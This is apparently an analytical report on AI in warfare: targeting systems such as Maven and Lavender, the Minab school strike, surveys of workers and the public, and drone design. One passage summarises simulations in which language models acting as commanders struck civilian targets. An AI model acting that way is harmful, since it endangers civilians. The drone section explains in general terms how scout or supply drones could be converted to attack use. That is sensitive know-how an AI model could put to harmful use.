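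The argument that "someone else will build it" depends partly on how likely a rival is to deliver the system and how harmful the rival's version would be, which people seldom estimate. Suppose a refusal leaves an 80 per cent chance that a rival delivers an equally harmful system. The refusal then prevents a fifth of the expected harm, and may delay the rest. If the rival's system would instead do more than 1.25 times as much harm, refusing increases the expected harm, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1.

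It also matters whether the participant would have any influence. A company cannot claim much credit for its good intentions if it hands over a model that the ministry can retrain in a week. Galliott concedes that profit sometimes outweighs morality in the arms industry and wants governments to share the responsibility.

Another reply is that comparing outcomes is not enough to decide what a person should do. The British philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more zealous chemist will take the post. If only consequences counted, he should probably accept. Williams thought this reasoning overlooked the importance of George himself doing the work, against convictions around which he had built his life. On this view, replaceability weakens the argument that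 refusing would prevent the harm, but not the objection to doing the work oneself.

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that developed software to detect and classify objects in images. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020) recount in *“Cool Projects” or “Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?”* that thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018, several resigned, and Google announced that it would not renew its contract. The Pentagon carried on with other companies, so whether the protest succeeded depends on whether it aimed to stop the software or only to keep Google's staff from building it.

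### Whose war it is

None of these tests depends on what the army is fighting for. Jeff McMahan and other "revisionist" philosophers think the cause matters more than the kind of work. They reject Walzer's view that people lose their right to life merely by being dangerous, and think it depends instead on whether they are responsible for a wrongful threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Kurdish fighters who rescued Yazidis from genocide by the Islamic State group. The fighters threatened their opponents' lives, but for an excellent reason, and it would be strange to say that this gave the Islamic State a right to kill them.

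Civilians can share responsibility for an unjust war. On the revisionist view as Bazargan describes it, scientists and engineers who contribute to such a war, and could recognise that they are doing so, can be morally liable to be killed if their work endangers innocent people and nothing less would avert the threat. The law forbids such attacks, and revisionists need not want to change it. For people deciding what work to accept, this view implies that scheduling fuel for an invasion may well be worse than writing targeting software for the country under attack.

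The standard objection is a dilemma about how much responsibility makes someone a legitimate target. In modern industrial countries, as much as a quarter of the population works in war-related industries. If a little responsibility is enough, a great many civilians become legitimate targets. If it takes a lot, many soldiers who contribute almost nothing are exempt too, and nobody could fight a war without killing people who are not liable. This is a serious problem for a theory of who may be killed, but much less serious for a company deciding whether to sign a contract, because nothing terrible follows from admitting that many people bear a small share of the blame.

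Self-deception is a bigger problem for the company. Soldiers and their leaders almost always believe that their cause is just, and a supplier's employees have a strong incentive to agree. The cause may be just in the current war but not in the next, when the customer will probably still have the software. A reviewer therefore needs to judge the customer and the kind of work separately. A country defending itself is still not permitted to use a detector that cannot tell a bus from a troop carrier.

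### Five safety tests

A system can pass every moral test and still be dangerous because it does not work well enough for its job. Five questions help to determine whether it works well enough.

| Test | What the reviewer has to establish |
|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Whom a false alarm harms, whom a miss harms, and how badly |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone would notice a mistake and could undo it |
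| Time to check | Whether a person has enough time and information to reject the output |
| Behaviour under deception | How well the system works when an opponent chooses what it sees |
| Ease of repurposing | What somebody would have to add to move it to a more harmful use |

The results of these tests do not add up to a single score. Missile interception leaves no time for a human check, but a false alarm may only waste an interceptor. Mistakes in a database of residents' movements can affect someone for years, even though there is plenty of time for a person to check it.

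The harm each kind of error would do determines how sure one should be before acting. Let *p* be the probability that a flagged vehicle is military, *F* the harm from acting against a civilian vehicle, and *M* the harm from leaving a military one alone. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*F* from acting and *pM* from holding back, so acting is better only if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

In the invented example of the 10,000 vehicles, 48 per cent of the detector's flags were correct. Suppose planners regard running into an enemy truck as 50 times as bad as a needless detour. They should divert the convoy whenever the probability of an enemy truck, *p*, exceeds 1/51, or about 2 per cent, so a flag easily justifies a detour. Now suppose a commander regards attacking a civilian vehicle as nine times as bad as letting a military truck escape. The threshold rises to 9/10, and the same flag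 is far too weak to justify an attack. The weights are moral judgements that engineers cannot measure. Nor is the formula a legal test, because attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target whatever the probability. The formula is useful because applying it requires people to state their weights before they see the results.

*Reversibility.* Planners can amend a wrong fuel order but cannot undo a strike, and surveillance errors fall between the two. An agency can delete an entry from its own watch list, but has more trouble removing it from copies it has sent to others. Reversibility also depends on whether anyone discovers the mistake. A mechanic who inspects a propeller by hand soon learns that a reported crack was not there. An agency that follows the wrong person may never find out, and it cannot trace the mistake without a record of which outputs led to which actions.

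The claim that a human approves every decision means little unless we know how long that person has to check each one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) summarises research in which supervising an automated system reduced people's awareness of the situation and made it harder for them to step in. It adds that time pressure can make oversight more formal than meaningful. To have real control, the person must be able to understand what the system is doing, monitor it, intervene, and answer for the outcome.

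If one analyst spends ten minutes on each of the detector's 189 flags, the review takes 31.5 hours. At 30 seconds each, it takes about an hour and a half, but the analyst may only have time to glance at the same picture the software misclassified. A reviewer should ask how many outputs each person handles per hour and what independent information that person can consult.

*Behaviour under deception.* Ordinary tests use pictures that nobody has tampered with. Suppose the enemy parks 200 dummy trucks by the road and the detector flags 90 per cent of them, as it does real ones. That adds 180 false alarms, so only 90 of the 369 flags, or 24 per cent, are now correct. The detector still recognises real vehicles as well as before, but its old test results no longer predict how many of its flags will be correct on this road.

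One of the clearest differences between the kinds of use is how much reason people have to deceive the system. Opponents have strong reasons to deceive a targeting or missile-defence system, and people under surveillance may hide their faces or leave their phones at home. Hardly anyone tries to hide propeller cracks from a maintenance system, although an enemy might still corrupt the maintenance records. The natural test is to let someone who wants to defeat the system choose the test material.

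*Ease of repurposing.* The trace of a component lists what someone must add to put it to another use. A model that recognises only the surface of propeller blades needs extensive additions before it can find trucks, while a general vehicle detector may need only a connection to a drone's camera. Reviewers should repeat this test at each contract renewal, because better general models and tools make repurposing easier. A system can do well on the other four tests in its current use and fail them badly if the customer moves it to another.

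### Do people draw these lines?

Surveys cannot establish which uses are right, but they indicate which distinctions employees and the public recognise. The earliest of three surveys is by Aiken and colleagues, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Between March and May 2020 they emailed about 4,000 AI professionals in the United States and received 160 responses, a rate of 4 per cent. Of the respondents, 38 per cent felt positive about working on Pentagon-funded AI projects, nearly 40 per cent were neutral, and less than a quarter felt negative.

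In an experiment within the survey, each participant read about one hypothetical Pentagon contract for which their employer might bid. The contract was to predict extreme weather for disaster relief, give soldiers augmented-reality headsets, or improve back-office operations. The relief and headset projects each had a US version and a version with allies. For the relief project, 86 per cent were willing to work on the US version and 81 per cent on the version with allies. Only 42 per cent were willing to work on the US version of the headset project.

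The gap is large, but each group had only 19 to 27 members. The 42 per cent represents eight people out of 19, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 23 to 64 per cent. The "battlefield" project was also a headset, so the experiment did not test targeting software or surveillance. Its most interesting result may be that people were significantly more willing to do relief work than back-office work. If they cared only about avoiding harm, the two results would probably have been much closer, so they apparently wanted to do some good as well.

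Other answers match the moral tests more closely. Just over 40 per cent said they would be more willing if the application were defensive rather than offensive. A majority said the same if the funding were for basic research only, though Widder and colleagues think that label lets people avoid questions about military use.

RAND, an American research organisation, later surveyed software engineers at Silicon Valley companies and defence contractors, along with graduates of leading computer science departments. Its 2022 report found that most were comfortable with a range of military uses, but about a third of those at the Silicon Valley companies were uncomfortable with lethal ones. People with strong views may have been more or less likely than others to answer either survey, and nobody can tell which. Both surveys are poor evidence of what AI workers think today, because they predate the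 spread of AI agents and the public dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which had tried to restrict military uses of its models.

The evidence on the general public is much better and more recent. In January 2026 Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 9,000 people, 1,000 in each of nine countries: the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Spain, Italy and Finland. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate how appropriate they found six military uses.

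| | Decision support | Human in the loop | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-lethal | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications |
| Lethal | Identify possible targets for air strikes | Suggest attack options during combat | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in every country, though its average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. People rated the three non-lethal uses above the three lethal ones in all nine countries, with larger gaps in Europe than in China and Taiwan. But the differences among the other five uses were modest, and people who approved of one use tended to approve of the rest. A statistical model with separate attitudes toward lethal and non-lethal uses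 fitted the answers only slightly better than one with a single attitude toward both.

That attitude was more closely tied to views of AI in general than to views on the ethics of war. Support rose by 0.45 points for each additional point in how beneficial people thought AI was for society, and by 0.17 for each additional point of hawkishness. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support for the six uses as a whole, but it was clearly associated with lower support for the fully autonomous lethal system. People who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may fear AI because it is powerful and therefore want their own army to have it, but a survey taken at one time cannot confirm this.

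The survey's examples probably blurred some distinctions. The survey counts finding enemy supply routes as non-lethal, yet this could easily be the first step towards bombing them. It calls the fully autonomous lethal example a "defense system", so that example's low rating cannot show what people think of defence and attack separately. The survey is good evidence that people object most when software kills without human control. It hardly tests whether they would distinguish forecasting spare parts from keeping a register of everyone's movements, because none of the six uses involves repairing equipment or watching a country's own residents.

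## Targeting: how AI helps choose what to strike

Most AI for targeting is decision-support software, which does not fire weapons itself. Staff use it to list possible targets, with a location and priority for each and sometimes a suggested weapon. The best-known product is the Maven Smart System, which the American data-analysis company Palantir supplies to the US armed forces. Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems have narrower uses.

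### From sensor data to a recommendation

Products differ, but a recommendation normally takes six stages. Take a lorry that a drone films beside a warehouse.

*Detection.* An image model picks out the lorry in the video and labels it. Other models search radar images or pick out radio signals.

*Fusion* software works out which reports from different sensors concern the same object and combines them. In the invented example of the truck detector, 90 of the 189 flags were correct, so the odds that a flagged vehicle was military were 90 to 99. Suppose a radio sensor also picks up a signal that military trucks send ten times as often as civilian ones. The odds rise to 900 to 99, a probability of about 90 per cent. This calculation holds only if the two sensors make their mistakes independently. If both reports rely on the same old map, which shows a barracks at that spot, the software counts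 one piece of evidence twice.

*Matching to a target file.* If the possible target is a building, the software looks up its location in a database of known installations. The blog post *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* explains that an American target record gives a whole facility one number and can list separate aim points for its buildings. The file records what a building is for, which staff often cannot learn from a picture, and any mistake in it passes to every later stage.

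Software ranks candidate targets by scoring them against the commander's priorities, such as air-defence radars before fuel depots. The ranking only compares candidates with one another, so one always comes top, even when none is a lawful target.

*Pairing.* The software compares the available aircraft and missiles by range, readiness and likely effect, and proposes one for each target.

At the approval stage, a person accepts, changes or rejects the recommendation. The legal judgements about distinction, proportionality and precautions should be made by this stage at the latest, but the person often has to make them using only the information that earlier stages have put on the screen.

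### Project Maven and "non-offensive" software

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. When Google's part in it became public in March 2018, the company said its software flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Employees rejected this defense in a protest letter, which said Google should not be in the business of war and asked for a policy against ever building warfare technology.

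Google's statement fairly described what the software computed. It left out what analysts might do with a flagged image, which Google did not control.

*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in October 2019. While most surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men, and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat told the broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected the claim of civilian harm, then opened a second review and never released the result.

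The software may have made no error, since there really was a vehicle. Someone still had to judge whether the people inside were a threat, and a better detector would not have helped with that. The case shows that flagging an object for a human to look at can be one step away from an attack. It is not evidence that Google's code contributed to the strike, because Google had announced its withdrawal 16 months earlier.

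The programme grew quickly after Google left. In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg that such software had helped narrow down targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria. By 2026 the scale was much larger. The Maven Smart System suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

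### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's Gospel system recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while its Lavender system recommends people. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said the military used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that in the 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day.

Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from Yuval Abraham's 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine, which drew on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender used surveillance data to score residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at its peak it marked as many as 37,000 people. Staff checked a sample of several hundred and found that about 10 per cent had been wrongly marked. The army then let officers treat the list much like an order. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target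 was a man.

If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. Checking every name for 20 seconds takes a little over 200 hours, or about five working weeks for one person. Abraham's sources also said the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant, so a strike on one wrongly listed person could kill many others too.

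The Israeli military denied that it uses an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that it assesses proportionality for each strike.

The dispute is partly about wording, since both sides describe software that combines intelligence about named people and that analysts consult when looking for targets. That is enough to make it a targeting use. The two sides also disagree about whether the software scored people and how carefully anyone checked the results. These questions matter most for judging the system's safety, but outsiders cannot settle them because the officers are anonymous and the army has not published its records.

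### How often the software is right

Public measurements of accuracy are rare. In 2024 Bloomberg published Pentagon figures for the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which had tested Maven heavily. People correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. In bad conditions, such as snow, Maven's figure fell below 30 per cent.

These numbers measure how well the software recognises tanks, but not how often it mistakes something else for a tank, which matters more to the people who could be struck by mistake. They are also nearly three years old, and image models have improved a great deal since, so the present system is probably better. But better detection need not mean fewer wrongful strikes, and Shabibi, writing in November 2026, finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The article's title mentions a rise in civilian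 deaths, but this does not prove that AI caused it, because heavier bombing or looser rules could have the same effect.

Speed is easier to demonstrate. A targeting officer in the same corps told Bloomberg that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. A buyer cannot tell from the hourly rate alone whether the officer saves time by doing less clerical work, such as copying coordinates between programs, or by thinking less about each target.

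### Whether people trust the advice too much

Human approval is a safeguard only if people reject bad advice. Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants saw a quick series of aerial pictures, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and said whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. A robot or computer agreed or disagreed at random before they decided whether to fire a missile. When the machine disagreed, people reversed their choice about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent, the level of chance.

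The researchers had shown participants pictures of the harm that real strikes do to civilians and asked them to take the task seriously. But the participants were not soldiers, saw the pictures only briefly, and could not look anything up. The experiment is good evidence that unsure people rely on a machine that gives confident answers, but weaker evidence about what a trained analyst would do with an hour and a second source.

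Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on its advice, but the relationship is not linear. Horowitz and Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were somewhat inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short introductory course could therefore make operators worse at catching errors if it leaves them knowing only a little about AI.

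### Language models in simulated wars

The Maven Smart System now also includes a language model, which The Decoder identifies as Anthropic's Claude. Such a model can summarise reports or answer an officer's questions, and it can also propose targets.

In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall had three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1, act as military decision-makers in 90 simulated crises, each lasting several turns and set in one of three regions. Drinkall counted how often the models chose civilian or dual-use targets and how many civilian deaths they accepted.

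All three models chose civilian targets, contrary to the rule of distinction, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90. The average number of civilian deaths the models accepted per strike also rose as a crisis went on, from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

Much stronger models have replaced all three, so the rates are a poor guide to how a current model would behave. The simulation also left out the lawyers, target files and approvals of a real headquarters. The nearly fourfold gap between two models on the same task is more likely to remain relevant. If a supplier swaps the language model inside a targeting product, the product may treat civilians differently even though its features are unchanged, so the buyer should repeat the tests after every swap.

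### The school at Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis, reports that they were three Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks. After the first explosion, the head teacher reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second missile hit.

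The school building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, removed the watchtowers, opened three public entrances and painted a sports field on the asphalt. The walls were blue and pink. Anyone could see the change in commercial satellite pictures. The school was not a lawful target, although the base next door remained one.

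#### The record that nobody corrected

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the main US target database, still listed the building as part of the base. According to press reports summarised in a July 2026 letter from 25 senators (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that was not connected to the target database. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the record.

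The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says the database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. At least two other intelligence databases have never been linked to it, and its automated successor is years late. Central Command officers preparing the strike reportedly created the coordinates from the DIA's data without checking it against current images.

The matching stage can fail even without a bad algorithm. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because planners relied on an outdated map.

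#### Warnings and staff

The military also had a chance to catch the mistake just before the war. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN) reports that senior commanders bypassed warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), also drawing on CNN's reporting, adds that the alerts were part of the target-development software and repeatedly called for re-verification.

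All of this rests on anonymous sources. If they are right, the software gave warnings, as a designer would want, and people overrode them. By CNN's description, the warnings concerned the age of the intelligence, not the presence of a school. A commander who saw the same alert on hundreds of records may have learned to ignore it, as often happens with alarms, but no published account establishes that this happened here.

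The US military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it remains unclear whether anyone carried it out for Minab.

Fewer people were available to look for civilians. ProPublica reports that the Pentagon had assigned about 200 people to a programme for reducing civilian harm, and that about 90 per cent of the programme was gone by the time of the war. At Central Command, officials cut a team from ten people to one, then refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Former members say they would have mapped civilian life around the targets months ahead and updated the no-strike list, which names places such as schools and hospitals.

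Those former members have an obvious interest in defending the value of their old jobs, and critics of the programme argued that the law and existing procedures already protected civilians. But the team existed to do checks such as whether a fenced-off building with a playground is still a naval facility. It seems likely that a full team would have had a better chance of catching the error, though nobody can show that it would have done so.

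#### Counting the dead

Sources disagree about how many people died. Türk (2026), the UN's human rights chief, used an early figure in a statement to the Human Rights Council. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has kept revising its count, which also covers a pharmacy beside the school. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives figures from the local prosecutor and a UN fact-finding mission.

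| Source | Deaths | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian health officials, in ProPublica | More than 165 | Most under 12 years old |
| Türk, March 2026 | A reported 168 | Pupils, teachers, staff and others |
| The senators' letter, July 2026 | At least 175 | About 120 children |
| Iranian state media, in Cohen | 182 | 168 children and 14 adults |
| Minab's prosecutor, in Shalev | 156 | 120 schoolchildren |
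| UN mission, September 2026, in Shalev | 157 | 123 children |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | At least 95 wounded |

The two most recent counts are both 157, and the prosecutor's is 156. The state media figure of 168 children looks like an early total for all the dead that somebody later mistook for the number of children, but that is a guess.

#### The inquiry and the UN mission

Within two weeks of the attack, a preliminary military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible, The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March. The Pentagon then gave the investigation to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted a first version of the report in April. The Pentagon has not published the report. In May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, went as far as saying that the attack "correlated" with an American strike.

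Cohen's sources also say that by early July nobody had ordered the third and last stage of the damage assessment, in which DIA analysts review all the relevant intelligence. This review almost always follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to take its place, and that the delay came from failures that went back years. According to the sources, Central Command also kept the interviews from commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran and could have learned from them.

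The Jerusalem Post's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report, summarises the main findings the UN mission published in September. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had launched an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. It held that US forces had gone beyond negligence and acted recklessly, because they knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. The mission also said that they had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The other accounts do not mention this intelligence, though they and the mission's account could both be true. The mission cannot bring criminal cases, according to CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

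Just Security's lawyers had taken a milder view. They thought that failing to verify the target broke the duty of precaution, but that a mistake based on old records fell well short of the intent that the International Criminal Court's statute requires for a war crime. They considered a military charge of dereliction of duty more realistic. The views differ partly because recklessness is a lower legal standard than intent. They also differ on the facts, because the lawyers assumed that nobody had specifically warned commanders about the wrong classification and did not address the reported alerts. An alert that a record is old makes it much harder to call the mistake innocent, even though it is not a warning that the building is a school.

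#### What AI contributed

Some points are reasonably well established. The US military used the Maven Smart System on a large scale in this campaign. The wrong classification was in the DIA's records years before the strike, so Maven did not create it. People had noticed the change at the site but had not got it into the target database.

Maven's part in selecting this building is disputed. Newser reports that former officials told the news site Semafor in March that human mistakes, not AI, had caused the strike. Officials also told reporters that an error by an AI tool was unlikely. But in September, according to the summary of Bloomberg's account in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), people familiar with the Pentagon inquiry said it had identified heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems as one failure, alongside old intelligence, the wrong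 classification and compressed timelines. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the site. It also quotes David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, as believing that a human made the final decision.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have recommended the school because the DIA's record was wrong, and a person could then have approved the recommendation. "Human error" would explain why the record was wrong, and "reliance on AI" why nobody checked it before the strike. Just Security similarly argues that a tool that took in the old classification may have falsely made it look like the product of analysis. *27 Years Later* suggests another possibility, that the building had been an aim point in a standing war plan since before it became a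 school, in which case the planners would hardly have needed Maven to find it.

Time pressure is a weak excuse for not checking targets. If a proper check of a fixed building takes an analyst two hours, 25 analysts could check 1,000 buildings in ten eight-hour days, and according to the senators the administration had planned the war for weeks. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career and that by 2017 he could barely find people for it. An army that buys software to produce more targets also needs more people to check them, unless it speeds up each check or accepts worse ones.

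#### Using Maven to take targets off the list

After the strike, Central Command turned to the same software to check targets. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that Central Command made dozens of changes to the software with Palantir and the Pentagon office in charge of Maven. It can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff have also added more public information, which in Minab's case would have included the school's own online presence.

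The new function uses much the same components as the old one. A model that compares a satellite picture with a database entry can support a strike when the two agree and stop one when they do not. Whether it saves lives depends on what staff must do about a mismatch. If the alert only appears on the screen, it may go unheeded, like the reported warnings about old intelligence. Maven cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself, so a mistake that an analyst fixes in one place may remain elsewhere. Nobody has published figures on how many wrong targets the checks have caught.

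### Signs that a data product has become a targeting use

A contract for "data integration" or "intelligence analysis" may never mention "targeting", even if the product could be used for it. The product itself and the customer's paperwork are better evidence of the intended use.

- Staff copy its output into target records. A former senior defence official, quoted in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*, described agencies building "target databases" on the Maven Smart System. Minab is a reminder that even the upkeep of such a database can decide who dies.
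- It gives an aim point. A supply planner needs to know which road leads to a warehouse, but only someone planning a strike is likely to need the coordinates of one part of the roof.
- It ranks people or places by the value of removing them. A list of suspected militants in order of score is a targeting product even if the supplier calls it a database.
- Its screens have fields for a weapon, a blast radius or expected civilian deaths.
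- Accepting an item sends it to the people who order strikes, without anyone entering it again.
- The customer measures success in targets per hour or per day.
- Damage reports come back into it after attacks, to update the scores or retrain the model.
- It maintains a no-strike list or re-checks targets. This work protects civilians, but it still helps decide what an army hits, and a school missing from the list can be as deadly as one wrongly listed as a base.

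Some of these signs are weak evidence on their own, since ambulance crews also need precise coordinates. A live connection to the target database is much stronger evidence, and a supplier's engineers can usually find it because somebody has to build and maintain it.

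## Drones: the same aircraft for scouting, supply and attack

Drones are hard to classify because an army can use nearly the same aircraft to watch a road, carry blood to a field hospital or fly into a tank.

### The parts and what has to change

The table compares three versions of a generic small drone.

| Part | Scout | Supply or casualty evacuation | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe, motors and battery | Light, for a long flight | Strong enough for the load and the trip back | Strong enough for the explosive; may fly one way |
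| Flight control | Same | Same | Same |
| Navigation without satellite signals | Same | Same | Same |
| Object tracking | Keeps a vehicle in view | Finds a landing spot, if fitted | Steers towards a vehicle, if fitted |
| Radio link | Same | Same | Same |
| Payload | Camera | Box, winch or stretcher | Explosive and fuze, or a release for bombs |

A drone's flight controller measures its tilt and rotation many times a second and adjusts the motors to correct them. It works the same way in civilian and military use, which is why the free autopilot ArduPilot could fly the drones in Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers.

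Navigation is harder in a war because satellite signals are faint at the ground and a jammer can easily drown them out. A drone can instead estimate its movement from its own accelerometers, but small errors grow quickly. A constant error *b* in the measured acceleration produces a position error of ½*bt*² after *t* seconds. If *b* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the drone is 18 metres off after one minute and 1,800 metres off after ten. Designers can correct this with a downward camera and software that compares the ground with stored satellite pictures. An evacuation drone may need this more than an attack drone does, because it has to find its way back with a casualty aboard. Resistance to jamming is therefore weak evidence that a drone is for attack.

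Turning a scout into an attack drone requires adding an explosive with a fuze and changing what the tracker does. A scout's tracker might keep a vehicle in the picture while the drone stays 300 metres away. If an engineer sets that distance to zero, the drone flies at the vehicle. The final dive needs more tuning, but much of the detection and tracking code can stay.

A supply drone that drops parcels may need even less modification for use in an attack. A parcel released from 80 metres falls for about four seconds, so a drone flying at 10 metres per second must release it about 40 metres before the target. The same calculation applies to a grenade, apart from differences in air resistance. A drone that lands to unload has no release mechanism, so it would need more modification to drop bombs, though its ability to lift a heavy load would be very useful to an attacker.

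Even an unmodified scouting drone is in targeting use if its operator passes coordinates to an artillery unit, so a supplier can be involved in targeting even if it refuses to arm its aircraft. For a supply drone, the more telling signs of attack use are a fuze connection, an arming signal, or code that steers towards a moving object until impact, because none of these helps to deliver cargo such as blood.

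### Terminal guidance

In terminal guidance, the operator picks the target and software flies the last stretch. This is mainly meant to let the drone finish the attack if jamming cuts the radio link, which often becomes more likely as the drone nears the target. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance. If the operator is 10 kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is 500 metres from it, the jammer's signal at the drone is 400 times as strong as the operator's. Hills and buildings may also block the link as the drone descends.

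The attack goes roughly like this:

1. The operator sees a vehicle in the drone's video and marks it.
2. The software stores what the vehicle looks like, searches each new frame for the closest match, and measures how far the match is from where it should be in the picture.
3. Flight control turns the aircraft to reduce that difference.
4. If the link fails, the software keeps repeating the second and third steps until the drone hits something or a time limit ends the attack.

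The tracker is necessary because targets move. A drone flying at 20 metres per second takes 20 seconds to cover the last 400 metres, during which a lorry moving at 10 metres per second travels 200 metres. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discusses the American Switchblade 600 as one example of guidance after link loss.

The software can fail even when the operator chose the right vehicle. Smoke may hide it, or the tracker may switch to a similar vehicle that passes in front of it.

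Even when the tracker works perfectly, nobody can call off the attack after the link fails, though the rule of precautions may require it. If an ambulance stops beside the lorry ten seconds after the operator marks it, the drone carries on. That alone does not make the weapon unlawful, since an artillery crew cannot recall a shell either. But it matters how long the drone may fly after the operator's last look. Twenty seconds leaves little time for the scene to change, whereas a drone that could chase a vehicle for 5 kilometres at the same speed would be acting on information more than four minutes old. A reviewer can ask for a limit on that time and check it in the code.

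### What a hit rate leaves out

Ukraine's June 2025 attack on the bomber bases roughly illustrates how much a drone success rate depends on who counts the hits. Ukraine's security service claimed the equivalent of 35 aircraft hit per 100 drones launched, while outside observers had confirmed the equivalent of 11 within the first week. The lower figure was a minimum, and several drones may have struck the same aircraft, so neither is a true hit rate. The attack is also poor evidence about terminal guidance because the targets were parked and human operators apparently flew the last stretch.

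A maker's hit rate for a guidance module also needs careful reading, because it may count only the drones that locked on to a target. In a hypothetical trial, a unit launches 100 drones. Jamming, weather and faults stop half of them before the operator can mark a target. The other 50 lock on to something, and 40 of them hit something. The maker can truthfully advertise a hit rate of 80 per cent, though only 40 per cent of the drones launched hit anything. If 4 of the 40 hit the wrong vehicle, correct hits make up only 72 per cent of locks and 36 per cent of launches.

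An army calculating its cost per destroyed tank cares most about the number of launches. Someone judging the danger to civilians needs to know about the four wrong hits, which the advertised figure counts as successes. Misses matter too, because a drone that loses its target still comes down somewhere with its explosive. A buyer needs the number of launches, locks, correct hits and wrong hits, and some idea of the jamming, to compare two products or tell whether the software made attacks safer.

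### Where a person still decides

| How the drone works | What a person decides | What the software decides |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control | The target, the path and whether to break off | How to keep the aircraft stable |
| Terminal guidance | Which object to hit | The last stretch of the path |
| Proposed targets | Whether to accept each proposal | Which objects the person considers |
| Supervised autonomy | Whether to stop an attack | Which objects to attack, and when |
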